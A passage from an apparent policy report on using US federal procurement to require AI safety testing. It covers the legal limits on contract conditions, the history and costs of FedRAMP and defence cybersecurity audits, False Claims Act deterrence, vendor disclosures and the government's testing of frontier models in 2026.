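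In *Kristin Mayes v. Joseph Biden* (2023), the Ninth Circuit instead saw the mandate as a buyer's decision about its own contracts, and reasoned that it would reduce absences, delays and cost overruns. The full court later vacated that ruling because Biden had withdrawn the mandate, which made the case moot. The Supreme Court never resolved the disagreement.

An executive order requiring suppliers to test all their models would probably fail under the Eleventh Circuit's approach, because testing models the agency isn't buying concerns the supplier's general conduct, as vaccination did, rather than the product. The government could reply that a developer's models often share code and training data, so a fault in one is evidence about another. That argument works for models closely related to the purchased one but is weaker for the others. Under the more lenient nexus test, the requirement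 would have a fair chance of being upheld, since a developer that tests all its models is arguably a more dependable supplier.

The legal risk therefore depends on the pathway. Congress could avoid the Procurement Act problem by requiring the tests in a statute. An agency acting alone would not need the president's authority, but a bidder could still challenge the requirement for unduly restricting competition. The GSA notice duty is much safer on this point because it concerns a product the government is using.

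### Conditions that touch constitutional rights

Even Congress must respect the unconstitutional-conditions doctrine, which stops the US government from using a benefit to make someone give up a constitutional right. The leading recent case on speech is *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), in which the Supreme Court struck down Congress's requirement that groups receiving money to fight AIDS adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court held that the government may define what its money pays for, but may not use the money to control a recipient's speech outside the funded programme.

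A requirement that a developer privately test all its models would probably survive a First Amendment challenge, because testing is mainly conduct and doesn't require the developer to express a view. A challenge is more likely to succeed if the developer must publish the results, endorse the government's account of AI risk, or change what its models tell private customers. Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects a model's output.

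The Constitution also limits how the government may treat a supplier that refuses. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from losing government work in retaliation for their speech. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic won on a retaliation claim in a district court in August 2026, but that a divided appeals panel upheld the Pentagon's designation in September.

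### European and international purchasing rules

In the European Union, a public buyer's award criteria must relate to the subject matter of the contract. Under the 2014 procurement directive, the criteria can cover how a supplier produces what it is selling, but not the supplier's general corporate policy.

In *EVN and Wienstrom* (2003), the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a criterion much like the all-models condition. An Austrian authority buying electricity gave bidders credit for renewable energy. The court accepted that aim, and even a weight of 45% in the award. But it rejected the criterion because the authority had counted renewable electricity that a bidder could supply beyond the authority's own needs, which rewarded sales to other customers. The court also held that a buyer may not use a criterion if it neither intends nor is able to check the bidders' information.

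A European buyer that demanded tests on models it wasn't buying would face the same objection. The buyer could, however, ask how the developer trained and tested the purchased model, provided it could check the answers. The EU would need a law such as the AI Act to cover the other models.

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement binds only the members that have joined it, including the United States and the EU, and covers only listed agencies and purchases above certain values. A buyer may set conditions for taking part only if they are essential to show that a supplier can perform the contract. The buyer's technical specifications may cover safety, but must not create unnecessary obstacles to trade. The buyer must base them on international standards where these exist and it is appropriate to do so. A government can therefore set its own safety test before standards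 bodies agree on one, but may have to change it afterwards.

A government would find it hard to defend tests on all of a supplier's models as essential to a chatbot contract, though it would surely invoke the WTO procurement agreement's exceptions for national security and public safety. In the 1990s Massachusetts penalised bidders that did business in Burma, and the EU and Japan complained to the WTO. They suspended the case after an American court blocked the law, so the WTO panel never ruled on whether a government can penalise bidders for unrelated business.

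A government could improve its chances under all these rules by limiting the tests to the purchased model, the models it was derived from, and any others that help run the service. The developer could then leave out a more capable model that it uses only internally, even if that model is more dangerous.

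## FedRAMP: a security gate for cloud services

Suppliers already accept a demanding security check before federal agencies use their cloud services (computing power or software reached over the internet). They normally have to pay an outside assessor to test the service, then wait for officials to review the results. FedRAMP, the programme that runs these checks, is the precedent people cite most often when they propose a similar requirement for AI. It also applies directly to AI products that run in the cloud, as the benefits office's chatbot almost certainly would.

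In 2010 OMB told agencies to move their computing to the cloud where feasible. Agencies vetted services separately and sometimes interpreted the same security rules differently, according to a ProPublica investigation of FedRAMP. OMB created FedRAMP in December 2011 so that many agencies could rely on one review. The programme, which GSA manages, began operating in June 2012, and agencies had two years to make sure the services they already used met its requirements, according to GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024).

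### The steps of an authorisation

Under the original process, which FedRAMP is now phasing out, a service goes through six steps.

1. The supplier works out the service's impact level (low, moderate or high), which depends on how much harm would follow if someone stole or altered the data or the service went down. Each level has a baseline, a minimum set of security controls drawn from NIST's catalogue, Special Publication 800-53.
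2. The supplier puts the controls in place and describes them in a security plan.
3. The supplier hires and pays an assessor from FedRAMP's approved list. The assessor tests the controls and writes a report, and the supplier sets out how it will fix the weaknesses.
4. An agency that wants the service acts as its sponsor. It reviews the documents and, if it accepts the risk, issues an authority to operate. FedRAMP's office then does its own review and lists the service as authorised.
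5. Other agencies can reuse the documents, though each still decides for itself whether to accept the risk.
6. The supplier keeps sending agencies security reports, such as the results of vulnerability scans, and an assessor returns periodically.

A central board of chief information officers from the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and GSA also chose some services, reviewed them in depth and gave them a provisional authorisation that any agency could use.

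FedRAMP ran for 11 years on OMB policy alone. In December 2022, Congress put it into law, replaced its central board and told OMB to write new guidance, which OMB issued in July 2024. The executive branch had set up the gate and the market for assessors around it long before the statute.

### Growth, avoidance and delay

Agencies increasingly used FedRAMP. GAO counts an authorisation each time an agency approves a service for its own use, whether it sponsors the service or reuses another agency's review. The 24 major agencies had 390 authorisations in June 2017 and 926 in July 2019, according to GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* (2019). By April 2023 they had 1,478, an average of about five for each of FedRAMP's 300 authorised services. Reusing reviews saved money, since the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) estimated that sponsoring a single service cost it about $380,000.

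Many agencies also bypassed the programme. In the 2019 report, 15 of the 24 said they did not always use it. One of them had 90 unauthorised cloud services, and the other 14 had 157 between them. Nine agencies still reported using unauthorised services in early fiscal year 2023. OMB had made FedRAMP compulsory but did not effectively monitor compliance. GAO did not confirm until fiscal year 2025 that OMB had a process for monitoring it. Because agencies used unauthorised services, suppliers had less to lose by not seeking authorisation.

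Suppliers that did apply faced long waits. FedRAMP (2025) described itself as "operating in crisis" in October 2024. Final reviews were taking more than a year, sometimes nearly two, and almost 90 services were in the queue. A newcomer could expect the whole process to take two to three years, if it could find a sponsor. In 13 years the programme had authorised little more than 350 services.

Updates were slow to clear too. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, complained in 2023 that approval for a significant change to an authorised service often took four to 12 months. At that pace, agencies would often be using an AI model that its developer had already replaced for everyone else.

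FedRAMP also conceded that its requirements had in effect forced suppliers to build separate government versions, which were worse and more expensive than the commercial ones. Nearly every service it authorised in fiscal years 2023 and 2024 was a government-focused product.

### What authorisation costs

Nobody has good figures on what FedRAMP assessments cost. The 2022 Act requires FedRAMP to review these costs regularly, but suppliers contract directly with assessors, so the programme "has no insight into these costs", according to FedRAMP's *RFC-0019 Reporting Assessment Costs*. That document proposed in January 2026 requiring both suppliers and assessors to report them. FedRAMP dropped the proposal five weeks later (FedRAMP, *Outcome from RFC-0019 Reporting Assessment Costs*, 2026).

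GAO asked 13 suppliers about their FedRAMP costs, and eight gave estimates for 2020 to 2022, ranging from $300,000 to $3.7 million. The estimates vary partly because suppliers counted different things. One supplier's figure of $367,000 covered only its assessor, while a small business that reported $3 million included staff, contractors and upgrades to its systems.

A fixed cost like this matters far more to a small supplier. The two hypothetical developers in the earlier example sell $8 million and $500 million a year to the government. Suppose authorisation costs each developer $3 million at the start and $500,000 for each year its service is on sale, and that each makes a 20% profit on federal sales before those costs.

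| Over five years, $ million | Small developer | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Federal sales | 40 | 2,500 |
| Profit before authorisation costs | 8 | 500 |
| Authorisation and upkeep | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| **Profit left** | 2.5 | 494.5 |
| Profit left if sales start two years late | 0.3 | 295.5 |

Authorisation costs the small developer 69% of its profit and the large one about 1%. A bigger system may well cost more to assess, but even at ten times the price the large developer would lose only 11%. On these assumptions, a supplier that expects to sell the government less than $5.5 million a year would lose money by applying. A two-year wait costs the large developer more in dollars, but it leaves the small developer with almost no reason to apply.

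Agencies can reduce this risk by letting a supplier win the contract before it pays for the assessment. In July 2026, VA clarified that a supplier can win a cloud contract without already being certified, according to *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids* (Edwards, 2026).

### Microsoft's GCC High

Large suppliers, by contrast, can have an advantage, because agencies may come to depend on a product before its review is over. This happened with Microsoft's Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), a suite of office software for sensitive government information. ProPublica reconstructed the case from internal memos, emails, meeting minutes and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

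The Justice Department authorised GCC High in early 2020, after its own staff and an outside assessor evaluated it. When the documents reached FedRAMP that April, reviewers asked for diagrams showing how data moved between servers and where the system encrypted it. Microsoft said this was too difficult for every service, so the reviewers asked it to start with email. Months later, Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that did not show where along the route encryption took place. Members of the FedRAMP team said Amazon and Google routinely provided this kind of detail.

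Microsoft's assessors apparently had the same difficulty. A former reviewer told ProPublica that both firms Microsoft hired, Coalfire and then Kratos, privately admitted they could not get the information they needed for a proper assessment. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share such warnings in confidence, knowing they might not want to criticise a paying client openly. Kratos says it would never approve a product it could not fully vet, and stands by its official recommendation of GCC High. FedRAMP placed Kratos on a corrective action plan, which the firm disputed.

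In October 2023, after 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, FedRAMP's interim director ended the process and told Microsoft it would have to start again. By then a refusal would have been very disruptive, because GCC High had spread to other agencies and to defence contractors, whose cloud services the Pentagon requires to meet FedRAMP standards. Agencies could use the product during the review, and FedRAMP's marketplace listed it as "in process", which was useful advertising. At a meeting that December, the Justice Department's chief information officer, Melinda Rogers, sided with Microsoft and criticised FedRAMP's work.

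A new director restarted the review in 2024 with a different team. The team could examine only two of the suite's many services, and found fundamental problems, including in how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how promptly it fixed them. In its summary, the team reported "a lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP still authorised GCC High on 26 December 2024, with conditions for continued oversight and a cover report that warned agencies of unknown risks. The team explained in the summary that refusing authorisation would affect several agencies already using the product.

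Microsoft told ProPublica that it had provided "comprehensive documentation" throughout, had fixed problems where possible, and had since met FedRAMP's conditions. It said it never received the 2024 findings. John Bergin, Microsoft's main contact with FedRAMP, acknowledged that something was always missing from the diagrams but blamed the lack of a standard for drawing them. He also argued that because FedRAMP had approved the assessors, it should have accepted their answers or taken its complaints to them. Microsoft hired Rogers in 2025 and says this was unrelated to the decisions on GCC High.

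Some of this account comes from unnamed former staff, and ProPublica does not report that hackers exploited the gaps that worried the reviewers. But the written reason for the authorisation is strong evidence that FedRAMP had lost the practical ability to refuse. Limiting how long or how widely agencies could use the product during the review would have preserved more of that ability.

Bergin's complaint about standards also has some merit. The problem is probably bigger for AI safety, because there are fewer agreed ways to document a model's behaviour than to document encryption.

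### Faster reviews with fewer staff

FedRAMP has since become much faster. According to its *Timeline*, it issued 144 authorisations in fiscal year 2025, up from an average of fewer than 50 a year over the previous five years, and cleared its backlog. It also cut its final review to under 30 days.

Part of the gain came from making final reviews less demanding. FedRAMP's board let them focus on whether agencies had the information to judge a risk, instead of trying to eliminate all risk. GSA told ProPublica that the programme's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough". By contrast, OMB's 2024 guidance had described an expert programme that could check suppliers' security claims.

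The programme also had fewer people to do any checking. In September 2025 it had 28 employees, after losing more than 50 that fiscal year, according to MeriTalk's *Waterman Teases New FedRAMP Cybersecurity Service for 2026*. ProPublica put the programme's annual budget at $10 million, the lowest in a decade. Former staff called FedRAMP little more than a rubber stamp, while GSA said the programme now had stronger oversight.

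The larger reform, FedRAMP 20x, which GSA announced in March 2025, changes the kind of evidence suppliers provide. Suppliers used to describe their controls in long documents, but under 20x they set up automated checks that continually produce data on a list of "Key Security Indicators". For example, instead of writing that every staff account needs a two-step login, a supplier might run a script that checks all the accounts each day. An assessor reviews the evidence, and FedRAMP decides whether to certify the service.

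FedRAMP tried this in two pilots. The first produced an initial 12 authorisations at the low level from 26 submissions, and the second an initial eight at the moderate level from 14. FedRAMP (2026) reported that assessors in the second pilot liked the collaboration but were unsure how deeply to test. The depth of testing matters because a script detects only the faults its author thought to look for.

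As FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced, the programme opened 20x to all suppliers in June 2026 with a new rulebook. It will accept no new applications under the old process after 11 June 2027. The rulebook replaces the impact levels with Classes A to D, and the term "authorisation" with "certification". According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, too many people had believed that an authorisation meant the whole government had accepted the risk. Suppliers also now set many of the details that FedRAMP used to specify within the NIST controls.

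After certification, suppliers must submit quarterly reports and notify agencies of significant changes (Davis Wright Tremaine, *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026*, 2026). OMB had wanted suppliers to be able to make individual changes without waiting for approval, which suits AI products much better than the old system. But notices are useful only if suppliers send them and agencies read them, and the record on both is poor. Most cloud suppliers were not properly following FedRAMP's long-standing procedures for reporting incidents (FedRAMP, *Initial Outcome of RFC-0031 Updated Incident Communications Procedures*, 2026).

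GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026) examined eight cloud systems at four agencies and found that the agencies had fully carried out continuous monitoring for only three. They did not always review the material that suppliers sent them. Eight systems are too few to represent the whole government, but GSA's seven-day notice of weakened AI guardrails also depends on agencies monitoring their systems and reviewing what suppliers send. More encouragingly, the vast majority of certified suppliers responded quickly when FedRAMP tested their security inboxes in July 2026.

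### What a certified chatbot has passed

FedRAMP began moving AI services to the front of the queue in August 2025. To qualify, a product had to be a conversational AI service for routine use by federal workers, and FedRAMP (2025) set five criteria:

- business features such as single sign-on and control over which staff can do what
- a guarantee to keep customers' data separate, and not to let anything a model learned from it leave the customer's environment without permission
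- demand from at least five major agencies, or a recommendation from the council of agency chief information officers
- availability through GSA's Schedule contracts
- the ability to meet the 20x requirements within two months.

None of the five is about how the model behaves, so a developer could get priority without showing any safety test results. OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise was the first product on the list, and FedRAMP later reserved places in its second pilot for prioritised AI services.

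As of November 2026, Perplexity, an AI search company, had just received the first full 20x certification in Class C, which roughly corresponds to the old moderate level (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*). ChatGPT had a pilot certification in the same class, and Google's Gemini for Government had one in Class B, equivalent to the old low level. Anthropic had products among the nearly 100 that had started the process. FedRAMP listed 557 certified services, 37 of them under 20x.

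Suppose the benefits office picks a chatbot with a full Class C certification. An assessor has examined the service's security, and FedRAMP has accepted the evidence. The evidence includes who can get into the system, how it protects the letters that staff paste in, and how the supplier finds weaknesses and reports incidents. The office still has to decide whether the security is enough for its own data.

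The certification does not show that the chatbot describes the benefit rules correctly or treats claimants fairly. It also does not show that the model's guardrails resist jailbreaks, or that the model could not help someone break into a computer network. A model can keep every customer's data secure and still give a user dangerous help, although security and safety risks overlap in places. If a cleverly worded prompt could make the chatbot reveal another agency's records, that would also be a security failure, and a thorough assessor might look for it.

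FedRAMP also certifies a service, such as the Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform, rather than a particular model. A developer may later put a much more capable model behind the same service. Agencies might receive notice of the change, but the security review would not require anyone to test what the new model can do.

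## Attestation and audit in federal cybersecurity mandates

A government has three main ways to check whether a supplier meets a contract condition. It can accept the supplier's signed statement, have an outside auditor inspect the supplier, or have a laboratory test the product. US cybersecurity rules have used all three, so they are a good test of the third premise, that someone can check whether suppliers comply. In 2026 the government retreated from the first two. OMB dropped its common attestation for software in January, and in July the Pentagon suspended outside audits of its contractors before they became compulsory.

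### What software suppliers signed

In 2020 hackers hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network-management software and used it to break into nine federal agencies. In May 2021 President Biden responded with Executive Order 14028, which required agencies to set security rules for the software they bought. OMB memoranda then required agencies to get a signed "Common Form" from the producer before using certain software, as Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) explains.

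A senior executive signed to confirm that the company built its software in a secure environment, with controls such as two-step logins. The executive also confirmed that the company made a good-faith effort to keep its source code and outside components trustworthy, kept records of where components came from, and checked for vulnerabilities. A company that couldn't confirm all this could submit a plan for closing the gaps, or use a report from a FedRAMP-approved assessor instead.

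The practices came from NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, but the agency normally saw no logs or scan results. It relied on the signature and the legal penalties for lying. That gives little protection against a fault the signer doesn't know about, and SolarWinds did not know that intruders had tampered with its update.

The form does not seem to have added much work for careful companies. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, written for SAFECode, an industry group that promotes secure software, Lipner did not find it especially burdensome, because a company with a mature security programme would produce the evidence anyway. His main complaint was that the form covered only some of NIST's practices.

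OMB's director disagreed, and on 23 January he withdrew the requirement in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026). He called the process unproven and burdensome, and wrote that it "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". He also objected that it had diverted agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs, and had ignored insecure hardware. He gave no figures on the form's cost, or on whether software from companies that had signed it was safer.

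The form had little legal protection by then. The standard process had applied across the government only since 2024, and the Trump administration had already dropped a Biden plan to write the form into the FAR, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026). Agencies may still ask for the form or for a "software bill of materials", which lists a product's components, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026). In *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026), Morrison Foerster expects this ad hoc approach to create more uncertainty for suppliers.

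### Defence contractors and the audits that didn't start

The Pentagon has spent much longer trying to move from suppliers' own statements to audits. The effort dates to a 2010 executive order in which President Obama replaced agencies' various labels for sensitive but unclassified material with one category, controlled unclassified information. Contractors hold a great deal of this material, such as technical drawings of weapon parts. Since 2016 the Pentagon has required them to protect it with 110 NIST security measures, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026).

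At first, contractors certified their own compliance. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general audited nine of them and found that they lacked many of the required security measures, including some of the most basic, as Schoemaker recounts. Nine companies can't represent an industry of about 200,000, but the findings were bad enough to discredit self-certification, and Congress told the Pentagon to develop a consistent framework. The Pentagon created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020.

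The original plan would have required on-site checks of most suppliers before they could win a contract. Companies objected to the complexity and the cost of outside audits. Small businesses, roughly three-quarters of the defence industry, objected most. The Pentagon then cut the number of suppliers needing an audit from 221,286 to 78,085. It finished the programme rule in October 2024 and the matching contract clauses in September 2025.

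McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026) sets out the planned rollout:

| Start date | Planned requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 10 November 2025 | Self-assessments | In force |
| 10 November 2026 | Outside audits for many contractors with sensitive information | Suspended |
| 10 November 2027 | Government assessments for the most sensitive work | Suspended |
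| 10 November 2028, at the latest | Full inclusion in defence contracts | Suspended |

The November 2026 phase did not begin because the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, suspended it on 13 July. The department is relying on self-assessments and selected government-led checks during the review. Most contractors still assess their own compliance ten years after the 110 measures became compulsory.

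The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" for small businesses, according to Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*. Those costs are disputed. The department had estimated $4,042 to $117,768 per assessment, depending on the type, while the Small Business Administration put outside certification as high as about $593,800 per small firm (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026). The estimates may cover different costs, since the department's rule left out the cost of installing the security measures. A company that had told the truth in its self-assessments would already have paid much of that cost.

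The programme also had too few auditors. By December 2025 it had authorised 92 audit firms, with 633 certified assessors between them. To audit 78,085 suppliers once every three years, each firm would have needed to complete about 280 audits a year. GAO warned in March 2026 that the Pentagon had not planned for a shortfall. Officials said they could waive the audits if necessary, but frequent waivers would have undermined the purpose of the audits.

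The audits would also have relied on an outdated list of security measures. NIST revised the list in May 2024, but CMMC still used a version from 2020, with minor updates from 2021. Officials at the accreditation bodies said they could need up to a year to revise the training and exams even after the Pentagon updated its rules.

*Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon received more than 1,100 responses to its review, and that over half supported the pause. Most contractors would rather avoid an audit, so this support is weak evidence about whether audits work. The audit firms have the opposite interest, but they raised a fair question about how the Pentagon would now prove that contractors follow the rules. Davies acknowledged that the Pentagon still had to resolve this. She wants to replace "point-in-time" checks with continuous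 ones. The Cyber AB, which accredits the auditors, said it would support reducing duplicate paperwork and inconsistent interpretations of the rules.

By late October the review's task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Some of the pressure on contractors has outlasted the deadline. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that in a survey by Redspin, which sells these audits, most respondents already had the certification that requires an outside audit or were still working towards it.

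### FIPS 140 and the patched product

Laboratory testing avoids relying on suppliers to assess themselves, and the government has long used it for encryption. When agencies encrypt sensitive unclassified data, they must use a cryptographic module (the hardware or software that does the encrypting) that has passed tests under FIPS 140, a federal standard. NIST treats data encrypted by an unvalidated module as unencrypted.

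The supplier first freezes a version of the module and documents it. An accredited laboratory runs the module on inputs with known correct outputs, checks its design against the standard, and tests how it handles keys and errors. The laboratory then sends a report to a validation office that NIST runs with Canada's cybersecurity agency. Officials review the report, question the laboratory, and issue a certificate for that version.

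The queue for this last review has often exceeded a year. Suppose a supplier submits version 1.0 in January, finds a serious flaw in May, and releases a corrected version 1.1 within a week. If the certificate for 1.0 arrives the following March, agencies can buy a validated module with a known flaw while the safer version has no certificate. NIST has a shorter route for security fixes, but it still takes time. The rule can therefore discourage the most urgent security updates.

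OpenSSL is a widely used free encryption library. In December 2013, its developers disclosed that one of the random-number generators in a validated module failed whenever anyone tried to use it, although the module had repeatedly passed its laboratory tests. They decided not to repair the generator, partly because changing a validated module was expensive. Nobody seemed to be using the generator, and many cryptographers already suspected that its design contained a backdoor.

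FedRAMP relaxed its approach in 2025 to let cloud suppliers use updated versions of validated modules. This speeds up repairs but makes it less certain that the module in use matches the one the laboratory tested.

### The price of a false statement

An attestation is more credible when lying is expensive, and the False Claims Act imposes triple damages plus a penalty for each false claim. The company must have acted "knowingly", but that includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, so executives can't protect the company by refusing to look. According to McGuireWoods, contractors that misreport their security can face liability whether or not an outside auditor has assessed them.

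Even triple damages may not deter a supplier from attesting falsely if it expects not to be caught. Suppose a supplier has a $10 million contract and would have to spend $2 million to meet its security terms. If the government's loss is the whole contract price, triple damages would be $30 million. With a 5% chance of detection, the expected penalty is $1.5 million, so a supplier that cares only about money would sign falsely and save an expected $500,000.

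| Chance of detection | Amount recovered | Expected penalty | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $30 million | $1.5 million | Sign falsely |
| 15% | $30 million | $4.5 million | Comply |
| 15% | $3 million | $0.45 million | Sign falsely |

The supplier breaks even at a detection rate of 6.7%, so a small increase would change its decision. But that assumes the government can recover the full $30 million. If the supplier delivered a working product, a court may put the loss far below the contract price. With a loss of $1 million and damages of $3 million, the government would need to catch two-thirds of offenders.

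Whistleblowers raise the chance of detection. An employee who knows of the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and usually receives between 15% and 30% of the money recovered. Employees can see internal test results and emails that a contracting officer never will, and the reward gives them a reason to risk coming forward.

A company that fails an audit before award doesn't get the contract. Suppose the contract in the example would earn the supplier $3 million before security costs. The supplier would keep $1 million if it complied and an expected $1.5 million if it signed falsely. If an audit catches more than a third of false statements, lying becomes less profitable than complying. An audit can therefore deter false statements even if it misses many of them, as long as the threat of later penalties remains.

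Recent cases suggest how much the government depends on insiders. Whistleblowers started all four of these cases, which the Justice Department settled in 2025:

| Company | Alleged failing | Settlement | Whistleblowers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illumina | Sold agencies gene-sequencing systems with software vulnerabilities | $9.8 million | $1.9 million |
| Raytheon and Nightwing | Used a non-compliant internal system for defence work | $8.4 million | $1.5 million |
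| MORSECORP | Reported a false security score | $4.6 million | $0.85 million |
| Georgia Tech Research Corporation | Lacked required protections and reported a false score | $0.875 million | $0.2 million |

MORSECORP's case shows how far a self-assessment can differ from an outside assessment. Defence contractors score themselves on the 110 measures, on a scale from −203 to 110. MORSECORP reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, a consultant it had hired told the company that its true score was −142. MORSECORP did not correct its official score until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena. The company admitted these facts, whereas the other three settlements resolved allegations without a finding of liability.

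The Illumina case is the closest to AI safety, because it concerned the security of a product rather than a contractor's office network. The government argued that the claims were false even if nobody had exploited the vulnerabilities. By the same reasoning, a developer that lied about its safety tests could be liable before its model harmed anyone.

But the government must also show that the falsehood was material, meaning that it could affect the decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that calling a term material in the contract does not settle the question. If an agency knows about a breach and keeps paying in full, that is strong evidence that the breach was not material. An agency that keeps paying in full for a chatbot it knows lacks the required safety notices could therefore weaken any later case.

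### What AI vendors tell public buyers

The best evidence on AI suppliers' own statements comes from the GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments. The coalition asks vendors to fill in an "AI FactSheet" with 23 open-ended questions about how a system works, what data it was trained on and how well it performs. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 39 completed FactSheets and interviews with nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

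Two researchers independently scored the answers from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive disclosure), then resolved their disagreements. Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, with 16 of the 39 scoring a 3. On training data, 22 scored a 1. One vendor wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images".

Twenty-one FactSheets gave no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned a way of measuring performance. Others gave a figure that a buyer couldn't interpret, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". No vendor reported results on a publicly available dataset, so buyers could not compare products.

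The interviews help explain why. The coalition publishes many FactSheets in a searchable registry, and some vendors treated theirs as an advertisement. Others worried that competitors would use public-records laws to learn their methods. Many had built their products on another company's model and didn't know what data it was trained on. The coalition mainly checked that the forms were complete, and agencies often lacked the expertise to judge the answers.

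Kuehnert and colleagues still found the FactSheets useful for starting a conversation, because a buyer can tell from a vague answer what to ask next. They advise the coalition not to base a quality certificate on FactSheets alone and suggest combining them with independent audits, pilots and tests.

The study is a limited guide to federal AI contracts. It measured how much vendors disclosed, but not whether the disclosures were true. The interviewed vendors all had 200 employees or fewer, so the largest developers might answer differently. The FactSheets were also voluntary and often public. A developer might give fuller answers in a confidential form that it had to sign to win a contract, especially if the form asked for specific numbers.

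### Checking an AI supplier

The benefits office could rely on attestation for facts that the supplier knows and can record, such as whether it sent every notice that GSA's clause requires. If the developer's tests showed that the jailbreak success rate rose from 2% to 9% after an update, and the developer told nobody, an employee with those results would have the beginnings of a False Claims Act case. But the clause's vague wording would give the developer a defence, because an honest disagreement about what counts as "material" isn't a knowing falsehood. A clause that required notice whenever the success rate on a named test rose by three percentage points would be much easier to enforce.

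If the office buys through a reseller, flow-down terms could require the developer to attest as well. The Act can also apply to the developer, because it covers anyone who knowingly causes another company to make a false claim.

Audits are well suited to checking how a developer works, such as whether it runs the tests it describes and whether staff can release a model that fails them. The shortage of auditors that threatened CMMC should be less severe for frontier models, since only a handful of companies develop them, although few auditors have the necessary skills. The shortage would be much worse if the government required the same audit of every small company that builds on those models. An auditor that the developer chooses and pays also has a reason to be lenient, as FedRAMP found with its assessors.

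Laboratory tests give the most direct evidence about a model's behaviour, but FIPS 140 is an awkward precedent because an encryption algorithm has a correct output for every input, while a chatbot can answer the same prompt in many acceptable ways. Tests can also sample only a few of the prompts that people might try in order to misuse a chatbot. A certificate tied to one version would also recreate FedRAMP's old problem with updates.

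An agency could avoid delaying security fixes by letting the supplier install an update immediately and having government evaluators test it within, say, two weeks. The agency would run an untested model in the meantime, so it would need a quick way to return to the previous version. It might reasonably insist on testing first if an update added major new capabilities.

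## Testing frontier models as a condition of sale

Frontier models are harder to check than encryption modules, but the US government already tests them through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within NIST. In August 2024 its predecessor signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major models before and after release. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. Developers take part voluntarily, and officials were not blocking releases, as the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* noted.

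In March 2026 CAISI also agreed to help GSA evaluate models for other agencies. The work centres on USAi, a GSA platform where agencies can try out AI systems before adopting them. According to MeriTalk, CAISI chooses benchmarks, interprets the scores and runs hands-on tests. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) announced guidelines for assessing a system before deployment and tools for measuring its performance afterwards, but no minimum score. The benefits office could get good evidence that a chatbot performed badly and still be free to buy it.

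Outsiders may now see less of CAISI's evidence. Tillipman cites a June Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out a new executive order. The halt does not seem to have covered everything, since NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released after that report.

### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026) on 2 June and gave officials 60 days to create a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for developers. The benchmark measures how good a model is at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, consults other officials and then decides whether a model is above the threshold for a "covered frontier model".

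Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is building will be covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which it helps the government choose. These partners get the model early so they can make critical infrastructure more secure.

The order disclaims any mandatory licensing or approval of new models. A developer can refuse to hand over its model but can't opt out of the label, as Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute objected in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026). The disclaimer also leaves the government's other powers in place. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities.

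The benchmark and the framework were both due by 1 August. A White House official said the framework was complete on time, and staff went through it with selected companies on 4 August, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) explains that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, while the framework is unclassified but unpublished. The government had therefore produced nothing that a contracting officer could copy into a solicitation.

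People briefed on the August meetings described some of the framework's contents to Axios for *Scoop* (2026). It covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. During the 30 days, the government would keep a model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it, and log their access. In a second Axios *Scoop* (2026), from September, one source said that the definition of a covered model amounted to "you know what I mean". The article also reported that the framework had no process for telling the public about incidents.

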